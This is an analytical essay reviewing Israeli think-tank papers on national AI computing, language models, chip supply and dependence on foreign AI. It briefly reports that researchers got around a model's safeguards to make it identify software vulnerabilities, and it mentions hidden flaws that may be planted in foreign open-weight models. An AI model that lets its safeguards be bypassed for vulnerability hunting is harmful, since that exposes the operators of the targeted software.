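Earlier committees had also wanted a supercomputer. In INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, published in November 2025, Sobelman and Genkin trace the idea to Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, who proposed a machine that would rank about 20th in the world. It would have cost around NIS 1 billion from 2021 to 2025, and a fifth of its components could have been replaced each year. Orna Berry's committee estimated the cost of a similar plan at NIS 2.2 billion. Sobelman and Genkin calculate that 60,000 GPUs would also rank about 20th in 2027 among computers dedicated to AI. They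 consider the higher price of these GPUs broadly consistent with the earlier estimates because hardware costs for training double every nine months.

Their growth rate does not quite support this. NIS 18 billion is about eight times Berry's figure. At that rate, costs would take three doublings, or a little over two years, to grow that much, but the two reports are more than four and a half years apart. If costs do rise that fast, Nagel's budget is too small to reach the rank, and the authors expect it to fall short after 2028.

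### The November objection

Sobelman and Genkin welcomed the committee's admission that Israel was not where it should be in AI. But they criticized it for pursuing status symbols, by which they meant high rankings and the supercomputer.

An index averages many indicators, so its result depends on which ones the compilers choose and how they weight them. Tortoise gives much weight to technical totals, such as the number of AI models a country has produced and the number of LinkedIn users who claim AI skills, and does not adjust them for population. A small country will therefore keep falling unless it spends out of proportion to its size. Some indicators, such as the popularity of projects on code-sharing sites, are also easy to inflate. The authors estimate that Israel could help its citizens by opening many more government databases to the public and still not move at all in the Tortoise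 index or the one from the consultancy Oxford Insights.

Their best example is a document that two Israeli ministries published in December 2023, setting out principles for AI policy, regulation and ethics. Oxford Insights and Stanford University both counted it as an official national policy, although Israel had adopted none. Israel's place in both indices improved markedly in 2024, and in the Oxford index it passed the committee's target before the committee finished its work. Tortoise did not make the mistake, and Israel continued to fall in its index. The authors conclude that the error fully explains the improvement. They print no corrected scores, so readers cannot check whether it explains all of it, but the example does show that a country can rise in an index by publishing a document.

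This counts against using rankings as goals, but the supercomputer could be worth building whatever its effect on Israel's rank. On that question, the authors argue that companies, alone or with partners, have developed nearly all large models. In this decade universities produced two frontier models and about five foundation models by themselves, and dozens with industry. Even China runs its national effort through commercial partnerships. The committee's other aims, such as better public services, mainly require running finished models (inference), which takes far less computing power than training them.

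That last point holds for a single use of a model. The total depends on how often people use it, and a government that put AI into every school, clinic and tax office could need a great deal of computing for inference alone. The authors give no estimate of this. They support their claim that a state-run machine would be inefficient with what "most experts" would say and with better evidence from the existing tender, which took so long that the planned machine had become inadequate.

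### The alternative

The authors think the total computing power available in the Israeli market is what matters, regardless of who owns it. They again compare computing power to electricity, arguing that no government would put all its money into one giant power plant.

They support an academic AI center for research, which the universities would run. A newspaper report they cite put its cost at half a billion dollars. The state would cover any remaining shortage by giving universities vouchers to spend on computing. Ministries would get their own modest center for sensitive data about citizens, mainly to run existing models.

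Companies would rely on "sovereign compute", an arrangement in which the government encourages large American technology firms to build data centers in Israel with local partners. The authors claim that Israeli technicians could keep the centers running if a foreign partner withdrew. Private money would also pay for more processors than the state could afford.

The plan matches each kind of computing to its users, which neither the January target nor Nagel's machine did. It also relies less on any single tender succeeding. But the authors call it more cost-effective without giving a total cost, and they do not say how much computing it would supply or what incentives would attract the American firms. It would also leave much of the country's computing in foreign hands, the dependence they warned about in January.

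### Whether the authors changed their minds

They did change their view of the rankings. In January they treated Israel's fall in the indices as evidence of a crisis and presented their plan as a way to stop it. By November they considered the indices unreliable and warned that trying to climb them could do harm. They also changed their view of training. At first they wanted the country to be able to train a frontier model in three months, but later they expected industry to do such work.

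Their position on who should own the computers changed less. The January paper refers to both a national total of computing power and public money for a supercomputer, and it already mentions outside partners and access to foreign infrastructure. But in the Knesset, Sobelman described the NIS 4 billion as the price of a computer. The November article sets the national total as the goal and rejects the idea of a single machine. It doesn't mention a change of view, and it cites the earlier paper only to show that Nagel's proposal was not new.

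In November they wrote that INSS had recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processing units, citing page 8 of the January paper, but that number does not appear in the paper. The paper's target implies about 19,300 H200s, less than half of the American cap. Buying 40,000 H200s would have used 80 percent of the cap and cost more than NIS 5 billion for the chips alone. Weaker chips might account for some of the gap. If the 40.3-petaflops estimate also assumed 1,500 chips, reaching 1,289 petaflops with the same kind would take about 48,000. Neither text includes this or any other explanation, and the larger figure makes Nagel's 60,000 look closer to INSS's earlier advice than it was.

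### What the government did

The cloud company Nebius won the tender for the national supercomputer in May 2025, with an investment of more than NIS 500 million, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025). Companies could apply to use it from January 2026, more than four years after Naftali Bennett's government started the project. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) describes an allocation of 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips over the coming years, 70 percent for companies and 30 percent for researchers. Each company must request at least 16 chips, so at most 43 companies could use their share at once. The state also offers companies discounts through *Usage Vouchers for R&D Labs* (2026), which are similar to the vouchers that Sobelman and Genkin wanted for universities.

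JNS gave the machine's speed as 16,000 petaflops, more than twelve times the INSS target, but this comparison can mislead. Nebius has only about 4,000 processors there. The INSS figures follow the Top500 list of supercomputers, which measures speed in high-precision arithmetic. AI training uses less precise numbers, which the same chips process many times faster.

In September 2025 the government announced the AI body that Nagel had wanted, with NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). It became the National AI Directorate under Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, and presented its plan in August 2026. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that the directorate intends to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia processors within a few years, but the plan gives no budget for the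 purchase. At $135,000 each, 100,000 processors would cost $13.5 billion, about twice as much as Nagel's entire program. The directorate's total budget for 2026 was NIS 3 billion.

Officials seem not to have answered the November article directly, but their fallback position resembles it. Globes reported that the directorate and the Finance Ministry's accountants would settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for government and universities, while encouraging private companies to buy tens of thousands for industry. Cost probably influenced them more than the article did. The government was also planning to put its own supercomputer abroad, because construction would be faster there. That would undermine the committee's reason for state ownership and conflict with the authors' wish to keep sensitive computing within Israel.

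The authorities still disagree about how well Israel is doing. In the State Comptroller of Israel's *The State Comptroller Published a Report on AI and Cyber* (2024), Comptroller Matanyahu Englman said the decline in the rankings was "no surprise" for a country without a long-term strategy. The November article weakens the rankings as evidence for this, but the report also separately found that Israel had no such strategy. The Israel Innovation Authority's draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), released in April, warns that Israel's position will erode without a new strategy. Yet the authority's invitation to comment on the draft, *Launching a request for comments from parties in the tech ecosystem*, described Israeli high-tech as at the forefront "across every key metric". The authority had earlier pointed to Israel's high rank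 in founding AI start-ups and raising money for them, measures that Sobelman and Genkin had called misleading in January 2025.

They had also warned that advanced computing would strain the national grid in unfamiliar ways. In the summer of 2026 the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centers for four months while it reconsidered its policy. The freeze held up dozens of planned centers, and the American company CoreWeave decided not to enter the Israeli market. The directorate said it was working on new criteria and expected Israel to supply two gigawatts, enough for most of the demand. Both the government's fallback and the authors' alternative depend on private data centers, which companies cannot build until the regulator approves connections again.

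## Dependence on foreign AI models, cloud services and chips

Between October 2025 and August 2026, INSS authors published at least seven articles on how far Israel should free itself from foreign suppliers of AI models, cloud services and chips. Hadas Lorber wrote or co-wrote four. The difficulty in all seven is that replacing one foreign supplier often leaves Israel dependent on another. A data center in Israel, for example, still runs on chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, and many of its customers want American models.

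### A national language model

Antebi's 2021 memorandum included Hebrew language processing among its recommendations. In October 2025, Sobelman and Genkin went further, arguing that Israel's digital sovereignty, meaning its control over its digital infrastructure, data and core technologies, depends on having a national large language model.

The paper's first argument for an Israeli model is cultural. Models learn from text that people select, most of it in English, and chatbot developers add instructions on how to answer. A Western chatbot asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989 will describe a massacre, while the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek will repeat the official account or decline to answer. The paper concludes that models carry their makers' view of the world, and that an Israeli one would better support Israel's "national narratives". But DeepSeek's answers show what can happen when a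 state imposes its narrative on a model, and the paper proposes nothing to stop an Israeli government from doing the same. It also doesn't mention Arabic, the first language of about a fifth of Israel's citizens.

The argument from data control is stronger. People who use a hosted model send their data to the provider's servers. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can run on the user's own machines, so sensitive data can stay in the country even if the model is foreign.

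Training a model from scratch would take tens of trillions of words, and the authors doubt that so much Hebrew text exists. It would also be expensive. They put the total cost of developing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $850 million to more than $1 billion, and that of xAI's Grok 4 at $6 billion to $9 billion. Much of this money goes to computers that a developer can reuse. The estimate they cite for Llama is about $60 million for training plus perhaps $850 million for the data center.

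The cheaper method is to train an existing model further on Hebrew text. The Israeli text-analysis center Dicta made DictaLM 2.0 this way, using about 50 billion Hebrew words. Sobelman and Genkin report that DictaLM 2.0 outperforms much larger models, though they cite Dicta's own ranking. They write that with more computing power, Israel could adapt a much larger model, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

The paper's example of the need for a national model is a chatbot that the Israeli courts planned to give to about 900 judges, registrars and assistants. It uses Google's Gemini and keeps each case separate to reduce leaks and invented information. The paper's objections are that citizens' data may have to leave Israel, that processing costs at least 25 percent more than it would with a national model, and that a national model could work somewhat better. The endnote for these claims lists Google's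 "Israel Data Boundary", an option for cloud customers, but the paper does not explain why it would be inadequate. The price comparison uses Llama 3.3 70B, a general American model, because no national model exists. The paper also reports that the courts' chatbot is about 80 percent accurate, which would be a more urgent problem for a judge than the location of the server.

The article's claim that AI could not, "at least for now", develop genuinely original ideas is out of date, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. This progress makes losing access to the best models more harmful, which strengthens the article's concern about dependence, and it makes an adapted older model a poorer substitute. The article's suggestion of Llama 3.1 405B is also out of date. The model was already 15 months old at the time, and newer open-weight models have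 overtaken it.

*The Token Economy* (Lorber and Ben-David, 2026) makes a practical argument for Hebrew models. Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and companies usually charge by the token. The same idea takes more tokens in Hebrew than in English because of Hebrew's word structure, the larger number of bytes per character and the English bias of the training data, so Israelis pay more to process the same content. A model with a vocabulary designed for Hebrew would reduce this cost, although the gap is narrowing anyway.

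### User, owner and producer

*Digital Sovereignty* (Lorber, February 2026) proposes a single three-stage framework for dependence on foreign technology, including language models. A state begins as a user of foreign technology, which is efficient but risky. It becomes an owner when it builds domestic infrastructure and sets its own standards for security and backup, and a producer when it controls the core technologies and the intellectual property, "from chip to algorithm".

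Lorber describes Israel as somewhere between a user and an owner of AI infrastructure. Multinationals control most of its cloud services, AI services and data centers. Investors hesitate because projects cost billions of dollars and take years to pay off, regulators do not coordinate, and the law does not treat data centers as critical infrastructure. Electricity is also in short supply, and she expects data centers to add more than 2,000 megawatts to peak demand by 2050.

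She makes five recommendations:

- a national strategy that defines cloud services, data centers, AI infrastructure and data as strategic assets, with numerical targets and a multi-year investment plan
- new rules for financing and governing expensive projects, including public-private partnerships
- priority for data centers in planning the electricity supply, with faster licensing
- a "sovereign hybrid cloud" that combines government, private and global services under Israeli law
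- a permanent forum of government, defense, industry and academia

None of these would make Israel a producer in her sense. They fit what she calls strategic dependency management, in which a country develops the fields where it has an advantage and accepts controlled dependence in others. Such a country still buys abroad, which full independence would rule out, but it spreads its purchases, keeps reserves and plans for the loss of a supplier.

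Lorber does not keep to one of these aims. She favors managed dependence in the body of the paper, but her third stage is "comprehensive independence", and she ends by promising that her policy will safeguard Israel's technological and strategic independence. Some of the confusion comes from the stages, which place the whole country at a single level even though Israel is both a leading chip designer and a customer for cloud services. Ownership is also less clear than the stages suggest. She presents the arrival of Nebius, which runs the national supercomputer, as a chance to depend less on foreign clouds, but Nebius is based in Amsterdam.

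### The American order of June 12

Four months later, the US government showed how quickly foreign users could lose access to American AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

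The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws and that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

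Nobody seems to have published a measure of Israel's losses, so it is hard to establish how much this hurt the country. Israel was certainly exposed, since Israelis use Claude about seven times as much as the world average relative to population, the highest rate of any country, according to Anthropic's own index, cited by Times of Israel blogger Vainer. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande based its analysis for Israeli technology companies on press reports and Anthropic's statement because the order was not public. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built products on it, and they could go back to the older Claude models.

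INSS published Lorber's article on the order, *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, on July 1, the day access returned. A footnote still described Fable 5 as restricted, but her argument does not depend on how long the restriction lasted. She thinks governments used to worry about where their data was, and will now have to worry about whether they can use the best models at all, which she calls "access sovereignty". She adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. No American law explicitly covers such restrictions, but she warns that officials can still impose them at once.

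Here Lorber rejects full independence as "unrealistic and undesirable", a clearer position than the one in February. She wants Israel to negotiate long-term access with Washington and the AI companies, invest in domestic computing, and develop specialized models for defense, intelligence, government and Hebrew. She also proposes a permanent government body to track the country's dependence on foreign AI and prepare alternatives, and wants Israel to help write the international rules.

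Negotiation comes first on her list, but the June order gives reason to doubt that it would work. Britain, one of Washington's closest allies, asked for an exemption and did not get one, DW reported. Lorber describes the order as part of a policy to preserve America's technological lead. If so, a trusted ally might hope for special treatment. But Anthropic says officials were reacting to a specific security flaw, which good relations with Washington would not fix. An agreement could help more with models like Mythos 5, because Anthropic and the US government choose who receives them and were discussing international partners.

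### Computers at home

*The Token Economy* makes the fullest case for Lorber's second recommendation, domestic computing. A conventional program costs little to run for one more customer, but a language model needs new computation for every answer. Models that reason through intermediate steps use more tokens than those that answer directly, and an AI agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. Lorber and Ben-David expect falling prices to increase total demand, as happened with coal and electricity, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Their source for applying this to AI is Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, sells computing power. They do not estimate Israel's demand.

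INSS researchers argue that Israel needs "access security", meaning enough computing power even during a war, a global shortage or an export ban, but not ownership of the whole supply chain. They report that Government Decision 4255 of June 2026 set a target of access, within five years, to the equivalent of about 100,000 GPUs. As they describe it, the target is looser than the AI directorate's plan to buy that many processors, because it could include rented machines abroad, which Israel might lose in a crisis.

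Chips already installed in Israel would keep working if the United States stopped exports, though they would age and spare parts would run out. The chips by themselves would do little against an order like the one in June, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the parameters of their best models, and an Israeli data center cannot run those models without the companies' consent. Lorber wants Israel to be able to run advanced models locally "when necessary" but does not say which ones.

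The same limit applies to the suggestion in *Subsea Data Centers* (Eylon, 2026) that Israel study sealed computing modules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to the shore by cable. Microsoft kept one about 35 meters down off Scotland for about two years and reported that its servers failed at most one-eighth as often as servers on land. A Chinese project near Shanghai is designed to use about 30 percent less energy and about 90 percent less land than a similar onshore center.

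Eylon argues that subsea data centers would stay physically and legally under national control, most clearly in territorial waters. He acknowledges that the law of the sea does not specifically address such centers in the exclusive economic zone, which lies farther out. He also warns that enemies already target undersea cables and pipelines, and that repairing a serious fault would require raising the module or sending down a special vehicle. Subsea centers could ease Israel's shortages of land and cooling water, but they would use the same imported chips as centers on land.

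### A chip plant in Israel

Sobelman and a co-author wrote in an INSS memorandum (2024) that Israel would apparently never lead the world in making microchips but could become a dominant player in developing them. In July 2026, Lorber's *The Next Battle for Artificial Intelligence* reopened the question of making chips in Israel, which would seem to address the root of its dependence on foreign ones.

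Her case for an advanced plant, which she hopes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC might run, begins with Israel's engineers, who design chips for Nvidia, Intel, Apple and others. Designers who work close to the production line can correct faults faster, and she writes that raising the share of usable chips by a few percent can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Her only source for that figure is that the industry "widely" estimates it. A plant would also reduce the West's reliance on Taiwan and give Israel a larger part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to divide the AI supply chain among trusted countries.

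Lorber acknowledges large obstacles. A plant would cost tens of billions of dollars, and even $20 billion would be more than twice the Nagel Committee's five-year budget. It would also need a great deal of power and water, and enemies would want to hit it. She replies that Taiwan, Japan and Arizona have dangers of their own and that Israel has strong air defenses. But those defenses would have to protect another very expensive target, with customers around the world waiting for its output.

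Lorber points out that a foreign company's factory in Israel might supply the country with no chips in an emergency, because it would have contracts with foreign customers and obligations under other countries' export controls. The government would need rights to a share of production, which she suggests it could obtain in return for subsidies, or through advance payments, long-term purchase contracts and an agreement with Washington. She acknowledges that it could buy similar rights from plants abroad "at a significantly lower cost", which weakens the case for building the plant in Israel.

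Besides an advanced plant and supply agreements, Lorber considers four other options:

- making older or specialized chips, such as sensors and components that resist radiation, which weapons often need more than they need the fastest processors
- specializing in advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one unit
- extending Israel's existing lead in design
- dividing the work with the Gulf states, which have energy, land and capital

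She proposes a mixture called "selective strategic autonomy". Israel would strengthen chip design and packaging, make critical defense components at home, sign supply agreements, and study building an advanced plant in the future. This is sensible, and the state has already begun work on the specialized chips. The Israel Ministry of Defense has ordered thermal infrared sensors worth hundreds of millions of shekels under a program to strengthen domestic component makers.

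The seven formal recommendations go further than this analysis supports. The first is to make advanced chip manufacturing a national strategic goal, and another is a package of tax benefits and infrastructure to attract a plant. Adopting these two would commit Israel before it completes the economic and security study that Lorber says it needs. The others cover training, regional cooperation, a partnership with the United States, a place for chips in Pax Silica and a joint reserve of computing power. The paper has had little visible response beyond praise in My Awesome Newsletter's *20th Mailing* (2026), which compared INSS to the RAND Corporation during the Cold War.

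### Open-weight models, most of them Chinese

If Washington cut off access to American models, the quickest substitute would be a model Israel had already downloaded, and nobody could switch off a copy on an Israeli server. It would be worse than the best American models, but perhaps not by much. During the June restrictions, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the White House that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind the best American models", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

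*WAICO והמאבק על עיצוב הסדר העולמי של הבינה המלאכותית* ("WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the World AI Order"; Vaknin, 2026) is INSS's main discussion of Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai with 29 founding members, mostly from the developing world. Around the same time, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approaches the leading American ones on some tasks. Vaknin sees the organization and the model as parts of one strategy, in which China can gain influence without having the best model because good, cheap and open models may be enough to win over universities, companies and governments.

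He advises Israel not to join WAICO for now, because it has no budget or procedures yet and membership could cause friction with the United States, on which Israel relies for chips and research. He says the situation was different in 2015, when Israel joined China's infrastructure bank, because technology was then less central to the rivalry between the United States and China. He recommends that Israel take a larger part in Pax Silica, monitor WAICO, and write a national policy on foreign models that requires a risk assessment before any government office, critical service or security body installs one.

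The policy on foreign models is the most useful of the three, because Israeli companies can adopt Chinese models whatever the government decides about WAICO. Outsiders know little about the models' training data, and running a model locally does not reveal its hidden weaknesses. The more software people build around a model, the harder it becomes to replace. Critics also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies. Sceptics point out that the two models came out only about two weeks apart.

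This creates an awkward choice for Sobelman and Genkin's plan, because the best foundation for a Hebrew model may now come from China, whose censorship they used as a warning. Further training can correct some of a model's political answers, and inspectors can test it before use, but testing is less reliable at finding a flaw that somebody has deliberately hidden. A Chinese model is therefore easier to justify as a reserve for schools or office work than for an intelligence unit. An open model from an allied country would be safer for sensitive work, even if it performed somewhat worse.

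### The debate in November 2026

Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate, told a Tel Aviv University conference on November 9 that AI would soon run electricity, water and healthcare, and that countries without a plan to control it would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years. *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports his call for Israeli AI and data centers, balanced with foreign partnerships. Miriam Haart's opinion article in the same newspaper, *Israel built the Iron Dome*, quotes him as saying, "We need to build our own frontier model."

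This was a change of emphasis from June, when JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says* reported the view of the directorate head (whose surname it gives as Eshel) that Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to practical problems. The institute launched alongside his November speech also focuses on applications. Its nine national challenges include health, aging and education, and it aims to carry out five missions within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026).

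Haart, who ran a company that sold services built on other firms' models, wants the 2027 state budget to fund frontier model development. She compares it to Iron Dome, the rocket defense system that the Israeli company Rafael built between 2007 and 2011. The comparison supports her case less than it seems to, because the United States later paid for much of Iron Dome's production. A missile interceptor also stays useful for years, while a frontier model soon falls behind newer ones and its owner has to train another.

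Haart writes that a frontier model usually costs billions of dollars, but neither she nor Askal is quoted as giving a price for an Israeli one, and nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal on cost. Sobelman and Genkin cite a cost of $6 billion to $9 billion for Grok 4, about as much as the Nagel Committee wanted to spend on its whole five-year program. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* had already questioned the budget and infrastructure behind the government's plan. Israel would train an Israeli model on chips that still needed American export approval.

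Askal's examples do not require such a model. A water company needs reliable software that its own staff can inspect and that works during internet outages. A smaller model on local machines could meet those needs for much less money. Haart has a better example in cyber defense, where attackers may use the strongest AI available. Yossi Karadi, who heads Israel's National Cyber Directorate, wanted to scan government systems for weaknesses with an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had announced in April. When asked whether Israel had received access, he said, "I haven't succeeded in it now, but hopefully I will."
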